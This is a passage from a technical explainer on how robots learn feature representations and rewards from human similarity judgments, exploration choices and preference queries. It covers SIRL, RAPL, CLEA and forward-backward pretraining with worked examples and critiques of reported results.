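wᵢ = Σₜ p(t) |θᵢ(t)|

Here p(t) is how often task t comes up, and θᵢ(t) is the weight of feature i in that task's reward. On the day of the full favourite mug, the owner's weights were −2 for height and +4 for laptop distance. On the day of the steaming meal, they were +5 and +1. If the two kinds of day are equally common, height gets a similarity weight of 3.5 and laptop distance gets 2.5. If nine days in ten are favourite-mug days, the weights are 2.3 and 3.7, and the owner groups trajectories mainly by laptop distance. A feature that never matters to the owner, such as noise, gets zero in both cases.

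The model illustrates why similarity can be more useful than preference, though people may not average their tasks this neatly. If the owner wants full mugs far from the laptop (+4) and espresso cups close to it (−4) equally often, the average preference is zero. A network that learned only this average could ignore the laptop. The average of the absolute values is 4, so the owner would still judge trajectories to be different if their distances from the laptop differed.

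SIRL therefore moves the assumption about tasks from the designer to the labeller. The method still meets the first condition as worded, because the designer doesn't have to specify a task distribution. A robot's owner also usually knows better than an engineer what they will want from it. But nobody records the tasks a labeller had in mind, so an engineer can't check them for omissions, such as sleeping babies, as they could with a written list. Those tasks also stay fixed in the representation when the labeller's life changes. If the labellers are strangers hired online, the representation reflects what they expect of robots, which may differ from what the owner expects.

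The dependence is weaker than for a reward, though. A later reward can use any feature the representation contains, because the head can make up for a weight that is too small. In a query where all three trajectories have the same height, even a slight concern for the laptop decides the answer. Enough queries of this kind could therefore teach the network a feature that matters to the person only occasionally, but not one that the person never considers.

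### RAPL: similarity for one purpose

A designer who accepts that purpose shapes similarity can also choose the purpose openly. RAPL does this by having people rank videos by preference. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in simulation, before the experiments with real chip bags, cups and forks.

They describe a representation by the comparisons that follow from it. For a representation φ and a distance d, the set

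S_φ = {(i, j, k) : d(φ(i), φ(j)) < d(φ(i), φ(k))}

contains every triplet of videos in which j is closer to i than k is. Alignment means making the robot's set as similar as possible to the person's:

min ℓ(S_φR, S_φH)

where φR and φH are the representations of the robot and the person, and ℓ penalises differences between their sets. The definition requires only comparisons from the person, while the formula in the 2024 survey requires the values of their features. Because there are infinitely many triplets, the program learns from a sample.

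This definition would suit SIRL just as well, but RAPL derives its triplets from preferences.

The distance comes from optimal transport. For two videos with T frames each, it is

d(i, j) = min Σₜ Σₜ′ μₜₜ′ c(φ(oₜ), φ(o′ₜ′))

where oₜ is a frame of video i, o′ₜ′ is a frame of video j, and c is the cost of matching the two, such as the cosine distance between their embeddings. The matrix μ shows how much of each frame the program matches with each frame of the other video. Every frame has a total weight of 1/T, and the program looks for the cheapest way to match all of it.

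Take two videos with two frames each. Matching the first frames with each other costs 0.1 and matching the second frames costs 0.2, while the crosswise matches cost 0.9 and 0.8. Since each frame has a weight of ½, matching them in order costs 0.15 in total and matching them crosswise costs 0.85, so the distance is 0.15. (In practice the program adds a term that spreads the matches out a little, which makes the problem faster to solve.)

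This distance treats a video as a collection of frames and ignores their order. A video of a robot putting down a cup and the same video played backwards have identical frames, so the distance does not distinguish them.

To turn the distance into a reward, the program uses ten demonstrations of preferred behaviour. It finds the one closest to the robot's current video and scores each of the robot's frames by

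r(oₜ) = − Σₜ′ μ*ₜₜ′ c(φ(oₜ), φ(o⁺ₜ′))

where o⁺ₜ′ is a frame of that demonstration and μ* is the cheapest matching. In the example, the two frames would get −0.05 and −0.10. The robot earns more reward the more its behaviour looks like the demonstration, and the rankings have taught the network which aspects of the image should count.

### Results with 150 triplets

Tian and colleagues began with a simple two-dimensional simulation in which a robot pushes objects to a goal. The simulated person wanted the robot to avoid a forbidden zone in one task and to push two objects together instead of one at a time in the other. RAPL adjusted only the last layer of its vision network, which returns 32 numbers. With 150 ranked triplets, the robot succeeded about 80% of the time at avoiding the zone and 60% at grouping the objects, roughly as well as with the true reward.

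In the next test, a simulated arm had to push two objects together across a table. With 150 triplets, RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time. A network that learned the reward directly from the same rankings succeeded no more than about 10% of the time, and 300 rankings improved it only slightly. RAPL's success rate fell gradually with fewer triplets, to about 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. In a harder version, the arm had to group rectangular blocks and leave cubes alone, regardless of colour. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time and the other methods no more than about 10%.

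Part of this advantage may come from the ten demonstrations, which the direct method did not use to compute its reward. The demonstrations alone were not enough, because five other visual representations failed with the same kind of transport reward. But no baseline combined the demonstrations with a representation learned by direct reward prediction, so it is hard to tell how much RAPL's way of using the rankings contributes.

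In these experiments, a program did all the ranking using the true reward, so the rankings contained no human inconsistency. The researchers also used the true reward to choose a set of videos with a roughly even spread of good and bad behaviour, but with a real person they would not know the reward in advance. The simulated robots also had an advantage because their controllers received exact positions, and only the reward came from images.

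RAPL also transferred between robot bodies. The researchers trained the representation on videos of a Franka arm and used it to reward a Kuka arm. The Kuka did about as well as it did with the true reward, while the other methods rarely succeeded. In the two-dimensional grouping task, success even rose from about 60% to 80% when a longer stick replaced the short one in the training videos, because the longer stick keeps objects together better. The representation had apparently learned about the objects rather than the robot's appearance.

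The person's preferences stayed the same in all these transfers. When Tian and colleagues tested a simulated person who cared only about getting the objects to the goal, they retrained RAPL with 150 rankings.

The follow-up of December 2024 replaced the simulated person with a real one. For each of the three physical tasks, Tian and colleagues tested the robot in 15 arrangements, and the user marked its behaviour as good or bad. The table gives the share of good behaviour:

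| Training | Cup | Fork | Chip bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward learning, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward learning, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, no learned reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With only 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 is one or two trials, so RAPL's lead over direct learning with 60 rankings is clear only for the chip bag. Its lead with 20 rankings is large in all three tasks. These results matter more than the simulations because the rankings came from a person and the robot acted on camera images.

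RAPL can therefore learn from images and a few answers, which has not been shown for SIRL. But its representation is learned for a single preference, so a person who wants something else has to rank more videos.

How bad this exchange is depends on how many preferences a person has. SIRL used 1,000 similarity answers once, plus 70 preference answers for each participant's reward. If each new preference takes 150 RAPL rankings, as in the simulations, SIRL needs fewer answers once a person has 13 or more preferences. If 20 rankings are enough, SIRL always needs more. This comparison is rough, because the two methods ran on different robots with different inputs, and RAPL also needed examples of preferred behaviour. Still, someone who wants only a few things from a robot may do better to teach each one separately.

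### Mixing contexts

Researchers can reduce the influence of any single purpose by collecting similarity answers from people with different purposes, or from the same person in different situations. These answers will contradict each other, but a model trained with SIRL's loss can still learn from them.

Take the trajectories X, Y and Z again, and suppose that φ returns one number for height and one for laptop distance. Let h be the squared gap in φ between high and low, and l the squared gap between near and far. The squared distance between X and Y is then l, between X and Z it is h, and between Y and Z it is h + l. If everyone has height in mind and pairs X with Y, the loss with a margin of 0.5 is

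max(l − h + 0.5, 0) + max(0.5 − h, 0)

This is zero when h = 0.5 and l = 0, so the laptop can disappear from the representation. If as many people have the laptop in mind and pair X with Z, their answers add

max(h − l + 0.5, 0) + max(0.5 − l, 0)

With h = 0.5 and l = 0, the total is now 1.5. The lowest possible total is 1, and the network can reach it only if both h and l are at least 0.5, so the best compromise keeps both features.

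A feature that matters in none of the situations can still be missing from the representation, and someone has to choose which situations to include. If the designer writes a list of scenarios for labellers to imagine, that list is a task distribution. Recruiting people with varied lives removes the need for a list, but then the result depends on who takes part.

The evidence for mixing judgments from labellers with different purposes is indirect. SIRL's representation worked almost as well for held-out participants, but all ten people had heard about the same two features, so the study did not test such a mix. The multiview network of Lu and colleagues shows that a program can use disagreement about the respects in which things are similar, at least for pictures.

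Tversky's experiment with European and American countries suggests varying the trajectories as well, since people are more likely to consider speed if some trajectories are fast and others slow. This also requires the designer to think of speed, or to collect behaviour varied enough that it happens to differ in speed.

### Naming the respect

A designer can also specify in the question how trajectories should be compared, for example by asking which two are most alike in how they treat the laptop. Tversky gives questions of this kind, such as how similar English and French are in sound, as examples of an explicit frame of reference. If people can ignore everything else, as his model assumes, their purposes should affect their answers much less.

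For robots, the closest evidence comes from the contextual feature queries of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues. People could answer these queries, but naming the feature didn't entirely remove the influence of tasks, since one participant made an exception for a hand holding a spatula.

Goodman's point about redundancy applies here too. If the designer already knows that laptop distance matters, the robot can ask about that directly and doesn't need similarity queries. Similarity queries are useful mainly for features that people can't name, and the robot can't discover those by asking a question that names the respect in which to compare things.

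Bobu and colleagues suggest a way to look for such features without naming them, although they have not tested it. The robot would base each new round of queries on its current estimate of what matters. For example, it could show three trajectories that match in height and laptop distance, so the person has to compare them on something else. The answer might show that they care about speed, but it might also be useless, because any three trajectories differ in some way, and a person who has to choose may pick a difference they don't care about. An "equally alike" option, similar to the "equal" answer in contextual feature queries, would let them say that none of the differences matter to them.

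## Learning from what users choose to explore

Someone who has just bought a robot has little reason to answer several hundred questions about which movements are alike, but might happily spend half an hour choosing its sounds and gestures. Which behaviours they try and which they ignore reveals something about what matters to them. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić designed Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions (CLEA) to learn a representation from these choices, without a separate labelling task.

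### From a menu to triplets

Suppose that a robot's owner wants a video for its screen that means "I have your item". The menu offers four:

- A: a blue hand
- B: a red hand
- C: a blue origami bird
- D: a red origami bird

The owner plays A and B on the robot and skips C and D. CLEA takes this to mean that A and B are closer to each other, in the respects that matter to this person, than either is to C or D. With each explored video as the anchor in turn, the split gives four triplets of anchor, positive example and negative example:

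(A, B, C), (A, B, D), (B, A, C), (B, A, D)

The program then trains a network with a triplet loss, as SIRL does. The example resembles a real case in USC's *capturing the data that users naturally emit*, where a participant skipped several origami pictures and opened icons of a person's hand.

Longer menus give many more triplets. Someone who explores e options and ignores n produces e(e − 1)n triplets, so exploring three options out of 20 gives 3 × 2 × 17 = 102. Like the many pairs in a feature trace, these triplets carry much less information than the same number of separate answers would.

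Each triplet is also less reliable than a similarity answer, because nobody compared A with B. The owner may have played A because it showed a hand and B because the red caught their eye, but the loss still pulls the two together. CLEA therefore needs many choices, so that the reasons people share outweigh coincidental pairings like this one.

### Designing signals for Kuri

The training data came from a study of a design tool. Dennler, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *The RoSiD Tool*, asked 25 people to design four signals for Kuri, a small home robot that would help them find objects in a room. The signals meant that Kuri was ready for a command, was searching, had the object in its pouch, or had found the object but could not bring it. For each signal, participants combined one of 5,912 videos, one of 867 sounds and one of 2,125 head movements.

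Users had a practical reason to choose well, because they would have to notice and understand Kuri's signals while doing something else. After designing the signals, they worked on a word search puzzle while Kuri, controlled by an experimenter, looked for objects labeled with the hidden words.

The tool offered two ways to find a behaviour. It could show three options and ask which suited the signal best, with "none of these" as a possible answer. Participants could also search a whole collection, filter it by keyword and play whatever looked promising. On average, each person made about 73 exploratory actions, at 9 seconds each, and answered 15 direct queries, at 27 seconds each. The exploring took about 11 minutes per person, but it was part of the design work, and USC reports that participants found it fun and compared it to the video game series The Sims.

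These averages hide differences between people. Dennler and colleagues observed that participants tended to favour either the queries or the search. Those who favoured the search probably supplied most of the exploratory actions, so the learned features may reflect their interests more than other people's.

### Tests with new people

In a second study, 42 other people ranked Kuri's behaviours from least to most favourite. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić compared seven ways of learning features, including CLEA, self-supervised methods that learn from recorded behaviours without human input, and a network with random weights. CLEA features did better than self-supervised features on measures of all four requirements for a representation.

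The advantage in test preference accuracy differed between videos, sounds and head movements. The random network tied for the highest accuracy on head movements, probably because these are simple. They consist of the pan and tilt of the head and the state of the eyes over a few seconds, so a random function of them may keep most of the information needed for a reward.

The results were clearer for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features. CLEA-based features gave the best fit in 13 of 15 comparisons. This matters because a weighted sum needs few labels to fit, and many methods for choosing preference queries assume a linear reward.

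The number of features also affects how much a new user has to do. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated people who ranked four behaviours at a time for 30 rounds, and tested three ways of choosing which behaviours to show them. They scored each estimate of a person's weights by its cosine similarity to the true weights, where 1 is a perfect match. The highest average score for any method over the session was 0.93 with four features, but only 0.52 with 32. If CLEA can describe what people care about with fewer features, its users should have to rank fewer behaviours.

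USC reports that CLEA needed 80% less data from each new person than self-supervised methods did. This figure counts only the new person's rankings and leaves out the 25 designers' exploratory actions, about 1,800 in total, though the designers would have made most of these anyway. The comparison shows that people's exploration contains useful information that the recorded behaviours lack. It doesn't show whether the same people could have taught the robot more by answering similarity queries for 11 minutes.

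### The tasks behind the choices

CLEA fits no reward function during pretraining and doesn't require a record of which person made which choice. In this sense it meets the second condition for a task-agnostic method. But it still needs data from many people with different preferences.

If all the data came from one person designing one signal, a representation could fit every triplet by recording only which behaviours interested that person. Similarly, a representation that returned only the reward would fit RAPL's rankings.

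Choices from several people prevent this, just as similarity answers given for different purposes do. If one owner plays both hand videos and another plays both blue videos, the network does best by keeping both shape and colour, even though neither owner cared about both.

CLEA can pool people's choices without recording who made them, perhaps because it learns a representation with several dimensions, which can separate hands from birds for one person and blue from red for another. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments with simulated raters, pooling did badly because a single reward had to fit everyone and opposite tastes cancelled out. A representation can serve two people with opposite tastes, because triplets from someone who explores only the birds require the same gap between hands and birds as triplets from someone who explores only the hands.

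The first condition is harder to assess. The researchers didn't have to say which preferences people would have or how common each would be, but they chose four signals, and each participant was designing one of them when deciding what to play. Exploration is therefore more closely tied to a task than an answer to a similarity query, which mentions no task. In a home, the owner would decide what to customise, so the designer wouldn't have to choose the tasks. But the representation would then reflect whatever owners customised, which might be mostly sounds and lights.

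The second study tested new people on the same robot, behaviours and signals. Its results are good evidence that the features transfer between people, but not that they transfer between tasks. Someone designing a "low battery" signal might care about aspects that never affected anyone's choice of a "searching" signal. A partial test would be to train on three of the four signals and predict people's preferences for the fourth.

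Transfer between people may also have been fairly easy here, because tastes overlapped. In the RoSiD study, Dennler and colleagues set aside one participant, grouped the others' final choices by similarity, and suggested one item from each group to that participant. The best suggestion's cosine similarity to the participant's own final choice was higher than with random suggestions by 0.12 for videos, 0.14 for sounds and 0.13 for head movements. All participants were students at one university, and their median age was 25. Features that work for such a group might leave out what matters to an older person who has trouble hearing.

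### Ignored or never seen

CLEA treats an ignored behaviour as irrelevant to what the person wants, but the person may never have noticed it. Online shops and video sites have the same problem when they learn from clicks. *BPR* (2012), an early work on this problem in product recommendation, explains that the products a customer has not bought include some that don't interest them and some they may want to buy later. Similarly, a person designing the "searching" signal may skip a video that they would choose for "I have your item".

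*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) writes the problem as a product:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(relevant)

Suppose a behaviour near the top of the menu has a 90% chance of being seen and a 20% chance of being relevant, while another far down the menu has a 20% chance of being seen and a 90% chance of being relevant. People will play each 18% of the time, so a program that has only the record of what people played cannot tell them apart.

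In RoSiD, the tool ordered search results using a person's answers to the direct queries. It compared videos by features from CLIP, a network that other researchers had trained on pictures and captions, so videos near the top had CLIP features similar to those of videos the person already seemed to like. If a program counted every unplayed video as ignored, it would partly learn CLIP's measure of similarity and attribute it to the user.

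The harm this does depends on which unseen behaviours end up in the triplets. Suppose 100 of the 5,912 videos would interest a particular person. A video picked at random is one of those 100 less than 2% of the time, so treating it as irrelevant is usually safe. The risk is much greater for videos just below the part of the list the person looked at, because the tool placed them there for their likely appeal.

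The simplest remedy is to record which previews appeared on the screen and use only those. People still overlook some of them, so a more careful program could estimate how likely a user was to notice each one. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) describes an algorithm that alternates between estimating what users like and estimating what they saw. The algorithm can also use information about how people find items, such as through search, which would suit a tool like RoSiD.

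### Familiar robots and poor previews

People explore most when they do not yet know what a robot can do or what they want from it. In the RoSiD study, participants spent significantly longer on the first signal than on each of the other three, which took about equally long. Dennler and colleagues take this as evidence that the tool is easy to learn. It may also mean that exploration drops off quickly, but the researchers timed the design work and did not report how many behaviours people tried for each signal.

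Someone who has owned a robot for two years may go straight to a behaviour they know. Everything else on the menu then looks ignored, including behaviours they tried and liked last month. This is less of a problem for learning the first representation, which can use data from other people's early days with their robots, than for updating it when the owner's needs change.

Early exploration has its own bias, because people also try things out of curiosity. A new owner may play a silly sound several times without wanting the robot to make it in front of guests. In the triplets, these plays count as much as any other choice.

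Exploration works best when people can judge a behaviour at a glance. A single frame often gives a good idea of a short animation, but a person browsing sounds has to go by a name or description, because no picture shows what a sound is like. Their choice may then depend more on the wording than on the sound.

This would be a serious limitation for a robot that carries mugs. If a menu showed each trajectory as a line drawn over a picture of the table, people could judge its height and its distance from the laptop, but not its speed or noise. Someone with a sleeping baby might care most about noise, but it could not affect which trajectories they tried, so the network might learn to ignore it.

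Trying behaviours is also quick and harmless when the robot only nods or plays a sound, but clearing a table takes minutes, and a bad trajectory can knock over a full mug. The user study in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* showed participants a simulated arm because some of the methods it compared produced erratic movements. A simulator would make exploration safe for household tasks, but people in the SIRL study found it hard to judge three-dimensional motion on a screen.

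### Work since CLEA

*Improving through Interaction*, which the three CLEA researchers wrote with Bobu and others, examines which behaviours to show a person. Methods that seek the most informative question show behaviours that are easy to tell apart, but the behaviours do not improve as the robot learns. Evolutionary search shows behaviours that do improve, but they often look alike. The new method draws many candidates from the evolutionary search, sorts them into clusters and shows the person the centre of each cluster.

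Fourteen people used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a tabletop robot to express emotions. When they ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), the new one averaged 1.48, compared with 0.89 for the evolutionary search and 0.63 for the informative questions. They also found it significantly easier to use than the evolutionary search. A menu built this way could also produce better data for CLEA, since a person who plays one of two nearly identical behaviours and skips the other probably has no reason for the choice.

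But this study used an autoencoder rather than CLEA's features. The autoencoder learned a separate representation for each robot from recorded movements, with four numbers for the arm and six for the tabletop robot. Dennler and colleagues list their reliance on task-specific representations as a limitation and leave representations that work across tasks to future research. They suggest, among other options, learning from data that users generate themselves, citing CLEA. Other researchers have turned to language. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing*, people describe what the robot got wrong. The paper cites CLEA to support the point that ambiguous feedback takes more data to resolve than non-experts can practically provide.

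## Pretraining without rewards, then asking for preferences

Similarity queries and exploration both take up people's time before the robot has a task. Reward-free pretraining needs only recordings of what the robot did and what happened next, and people answer preference queries once there is a task. The VAE in the SIRL experiments also learned without human input, but it learned to reconstruct trajectories, whereas forward-backward representations, a leading method of reward-free pretraining, learn to predict which states a behaviour leads to.

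### Predicting where behaviour leads

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. Suppose that a robot in state s takes action a and follows π from then on. The successor measure records how much time it will spend in each state s′, with later visits counting for less:

M^π(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π)

The sum starts at t = 0, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly visits lose importance. (For continuous states, s′ stands for a region instead of a single state.) If each visit to s′ earns a reward r(s′), the value of taking action a and then following π is

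Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′)

The successor measure contains no reward, so a program can learn it from recordings. When a person later supplies a reward, the program can calculate how good a known policy is with just a weighted sum. Finding the best policy is harder because every policy has its own successor measure.

Imagine a robot that can hold a mug in three places: the left end of a table, the middle, where the laptop is, and the right end, where the owner sits. At each step it can stay or move one place. Let γ be ½. If the robot starts on the left, moves to the right end and stays there, its first step takes it to the middle, and that visit counts as 1. Its later visits are all to the right end and count as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so its visits to the three places are (0, 1, 1). If it stays on the left forever, they are (2, 0, 0).

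Suppose the owner's reward is 3 for each step with the mug at the right end and −1 for each step at the laptop. Moving right is worth −1 + 3 = 2 and staying is worth 0, so the robot should bring the mug. If the mug is very full and the reward for a step at the laptop is −5, moving right is worth −5 + 3 = −2 and the robot should stay.

### Turning a task into a vector

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, found a compact way to store the successor measures of many policies at once. They use two networks. The backward network B turns a state into a list of d numbers. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, also of d numbers, and returns a list of the same length. Training aims for

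M^π_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how often s′ appears in the recordings. The policy π_z always takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. When a reward arrives, the program turns it into a task vector by averaging over recorded states:

z = E[r(s) B(s)]

Substituting the factorised measure into the formula for Q turns the sum over s′ into F(s, a, z)ᵀ E[r(s) B(s)], which is F(s, a, z)ᵀz. This is the value of π_z for the new reward. Because π_z already takes the action with the highest value in every state, it is optimal, so the robot can act on a new reward without further training or planning. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning.

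With only three places, B can simply return (1, 0, 0) for the left end, (0, 1, 0) for the laptop and (0, 0, 1) for the right end. If we also replace the average with a plain sum and leave out ρ, the first reward gives z = (0, −1, 3). For a robot on the left, F then returns the expected visits:

| Task vector z | First action | F | Fᵀz |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1, 3) | move right | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
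| (0, −1, 3) | stay | (1, ½, ½) | 1 |
| (0, −5, 3) | move right | (0, 1, 1) | −2 |
| (0, −5, 3) | stay | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |

The visits after staying differ between the two tasks because the robot waits for one step and then moves right with the first task vector, but never leaves with the second.

B is the representation φ for a single state, and z serves as a linear reward head. F has no equivalent in SIRL, where the reward only scores behaviour and the robot still has to find behaviour that scores well.

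In general, the factorisation is exact only if d is at least the number of combinations of state and action. A real robot has infinitely many states, so B has to compress them. Suppose d is 2 and B returns (1, 0) for the left end and (0, 1) for both of the other places. The rewards (0, −1, 3) and (0, 3, −1) then both give z = (0, 2), although the second owner wants the mug at the laptop. The reward (0, 1, −1) gives z = (0, 0), as if this person had no preference. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

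In practice, d is usually 50 or 100. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) tested the method on 13 simulated control tasks. With good recordings, the method reached 85% of the score of ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the same recordings with the task's reward attached.

### How the two networks learn

Each training step uses a recorded move from s to s₊ under action a, another recorded state s* picked at random, and a task vector z. The main loss is

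E[(F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s*) − γ F̄(s₊, π_z(s₊), z)ᵀB̄(s*))²] − 2 E[F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊)]

where F̄ and B̄ are slowly updated copies of the networks. The squared term makes the predicted visits to s* from the current state match γ times the predicted visits from the next state. The other term raises the prediction for the state the robot actually reached. A further loss keeps the numbers in B uncorrelated and on the same scale.

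This training is circular, because F has to predict the results of policies that F defines. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, show that the usual proof of convergence does not apply, and in small test problems the method struggled to reach the correct answer. Their alternative learns the successor measure only for the policy that produced the recordings, then improves on that policy once. Its errors in the small problems were 100,000 times smaller, and its zero-shot scores across ten simulated domains were 24% higher on average. Most of the results below come from the original method, so some of its failures may be due to training problems rather than missing features.

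### Finding the task vector from preferences

In published experiments, computing z from a reward typically takes reward values for 5,000 to 10,000 individual states. A person can't provide these values. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with preference queries about segments, which are short pieces of recorded trajectories. Its method is called FB-PbRL, for forward-backward preference-based reinforcement learning.

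The simplest approach would be to train a reward network on the answers and use its output to compute z. Yang and colleagues tried this, and the learned rewards bunched together in the middle of the range and led to much worse behaviour than the true rewards. FB-PbRL instead looks for z directly. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in B:

r(s) = B(s)ᵀψ

Putting this into the formula for the task vector gives

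z = E[B(s)B(s)ᵀ] ψ = Hψ

so ψ = H⁻¹z whenever the matrix H has an inverse. Let B(σ) be the average of B over the steps of a segment σ. The Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers σ⁺ to σ⁻ is then

P = exp(zᵀH⁻¹B(σ⁺)) / [exp(zᵀH⁻¹B(σ⁺)) + exp(zᵀH⁻¹B(σ⁻))]

The program keeps B frozen and searches for the z that minimises the average of −log P. This is a logistic regression with 50 or 100 unknowns. Barreto and colleagues use a similar regression to fit a new user's weights, but their features come from other raters' labels.

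In the three-place example, suppose the owner prefers a segment split evenly between the left and right ends to one split evenly between the laptop and the right end. The averages are (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), so the answer raises the left end's number in z relative to the laptop's. It gives no information about the right end, which counts equally in both segments. Preference queries never reveal the absolute level of the reward, but the choice of best policy doesn't depend on it here. The discounted visits always add up to 2, so raising all three numbers by the same amount would raise the value of every policy equally.

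### When the loss is contrastive

Yang and colleagues point out that this loss has the same form as the one in SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled pictures. SimCLR trains a network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar embeddings to different pictures. Here z corresponds to the first copy, the preferred segment to the second, and the rejected segment to a different picture.

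The losses match if the reward is linear in B and H is the identity matrix. The additional pretraining loss approximately ensures the second condition. SimCLR also measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors, which equals the inner product only if all vectors have length one. Yang and colleagues say that forward-backward training normalises the vectors by default. But the average of such vectors usually has a length below one. For example, the average of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) has a length of about 0.71. The match with the cosine loss in their program is therefore approximate for most segments.

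The connection matters because SimCLR's loss is designed to train a representation, so the preference answers in FB-PbRL can change B as well as z.

### Fine-tuning the representation

The full method starts from the pretrained networks and repeats three updates:

1. It trains F and B on recorded moves with the usual loss, but with the current z for this task in place of random ones.
2. It trains B and z on a batch of preference answers, so that z points towards the preferred segments and away from the rejected ones.
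3. It trains the policy to choose actions with a high F(s, a, z)ᵀz.

Pretraining took about 20 hours for each simulated robot, and fine-tuning took about ten more for each task. Fine-tuning fits B to one person's preference for one task, so each new task needs its own fine-tuning, which can start from the pretrained copy. If B stays frozen instead, a new task requires only a new z.

### Frozen and fine-tuned scores

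Yang and colleagues tested both versions on 16 simulated control tasks, four in each of four domains. Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped are legged robots with tasks such as running, standing or jumping. PointMass is a point that has to reach a goal in a maze of four rooms. The recordings for each domain contained 5 million steps, collected by a program that seeks out unfamiliar states. For every task, a script compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments by their true reward. It labeled a pair a tie when the difference was small, except in PointMass.

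The table shows average scores over the four tasks in each domain, where the maximum is 1,000. (The averages come from the individual task scores. For Cheetah with a frozen representation, the paper prints 344.7, but its four scores average 424.)

| Domain | Best earlier preference method | FB-PbRL, frozen | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned | Frozen, z from true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 | 386 |
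| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 | 720 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 | 562 |
| PointMass | 337 | 69 | 571 | 399 |

The frozen and fine-tuned versions start from the same networks and receive the same kind and number of preference answers, but only the fine-tuned networks can change once the task is known. The gap between them is therefore an unusually direct measure of what the pretrained model lacked for these tasks. It is 198 points for Cheetah, 230 for Walker, 184 for Quadruped and 502 for PointMass.

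But part of the gap probably arose because the preferences led to a poor z. The last column also uses a frozen model, but computes z from the true rewards of 10,000 recorded steps. This raises Walker's score from 533 to 720, so a poor z probably accounts for most of Walker's 230-point gap and about two thirds of PointMass's. For Cheetah and Quadruped, the true rewards did not help at all, which suggests that the weakness was in the pretrained model.

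A second experiment made the comparison fairer by building the preference pairs from only 10,000 recorded steps. Fine-tuning scored 645 for Cheetah, 699 for Walker, 826 for Quadruped and 501 for PointMass. In three of the four domains, this still beat the frozen model with true rewards, by 103 to 265 points. Better preference queries would probably not make up that difference while the model stays frozen.

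The missing part could be in B, if B lacks something the reward depends on, or in F and the policy, if they are inaccurate for this z. To test B, Yang and colleagues fitted the true rewards by linear regression on its frozen output. They describe the errors as extremely low, but the mean squared error for a walking Cheetah was 0.058, a typical error of 0.24 on rewards that run from 0 to 1. For PointMass, the errors were at most 0.004, but hardly any recorded state earns a reward there, so predicting zero everywhere would also give a small error. The goal that the robot almost never reached had the lowest error of all. These figures don't show that B was complete, and the legged robots' errors suggest that it wasn't.

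Touati and Ollivier had expected such a loss. They wrote that a task-agnostic method may not perform best on any particular reward, and suggested a larger d or fine-tuning as remedies.

### Fewer answers and human answers

FB-PbRL still performs well with fewer labels. For Quadruped, cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered the fine-tuned score by only about 10%. For Walker, the score also fell gradually, though with fewer than 500 pairs it dropped slightly below that of a zero-shot method with access to the true rewards. When the script gave wrong answers to 20% of the Quadruped queries, FB-PbRL still beat the other preference methods. A person could realistically give 200 answers, but these came from a script that judged only by the true reward.

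Three data sets had human labels. In one, a simulated arm pressed a button, and FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time after 200 human comparisons, compared with 70% for LiRE, an earlier method that learns a reward from ranked lists of trajectories. The other two used a simulated hand that turned a pen, with 100 human comparisons. FB-PbRL scored 70 with recordings of human demonstrations and 89 with recordings from a program that imitated people. DPPO, which trains a policy on preferences without a reward model, scored 76 and 75, respectively.

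The pen results provide little evidence that FB-PbRL learns well from people. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the human labels in the first pen data set contradicted the true reward, as did 55% in the second. A method that followed those labels should have done badly on the true reward. Ordinary forward-backward pretraining failed on this task, so the researchers added encoders and a component that imitates the recorded actions. Imitation may explain much of the score, and the researchers report no version without preferences for comparison.

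### What the recordings leave out

The worst failure was in the PointMass maze. The point starts in the top left room, and most of the recordings come from there. After fine-tuning, FB-PbRL scored 927 when the goal was in that room and 6 when it was in the bottom right room, which the recordings barely cover. Preferences can't make up for this lack of data, because if almost no segment reaches the goal, the answers contain hardly any information about where it is, and the networks have too few examples to learn how to get there. Every other preference method in the comparison also scored below 80 on this goal.

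A home robot would have the same problem. If it has always carried mugs at one speed, its recordings contain no examples that could teach it to carry one slowly and quietly past a sleeping baby. Similarity queries have this limit too, but the person answering them sees the trajectories and might notice that they all look equally fast. In reward-free pretraining, nobody needs to look at the recordings before the first task.

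### The tasks hidden in pretraining

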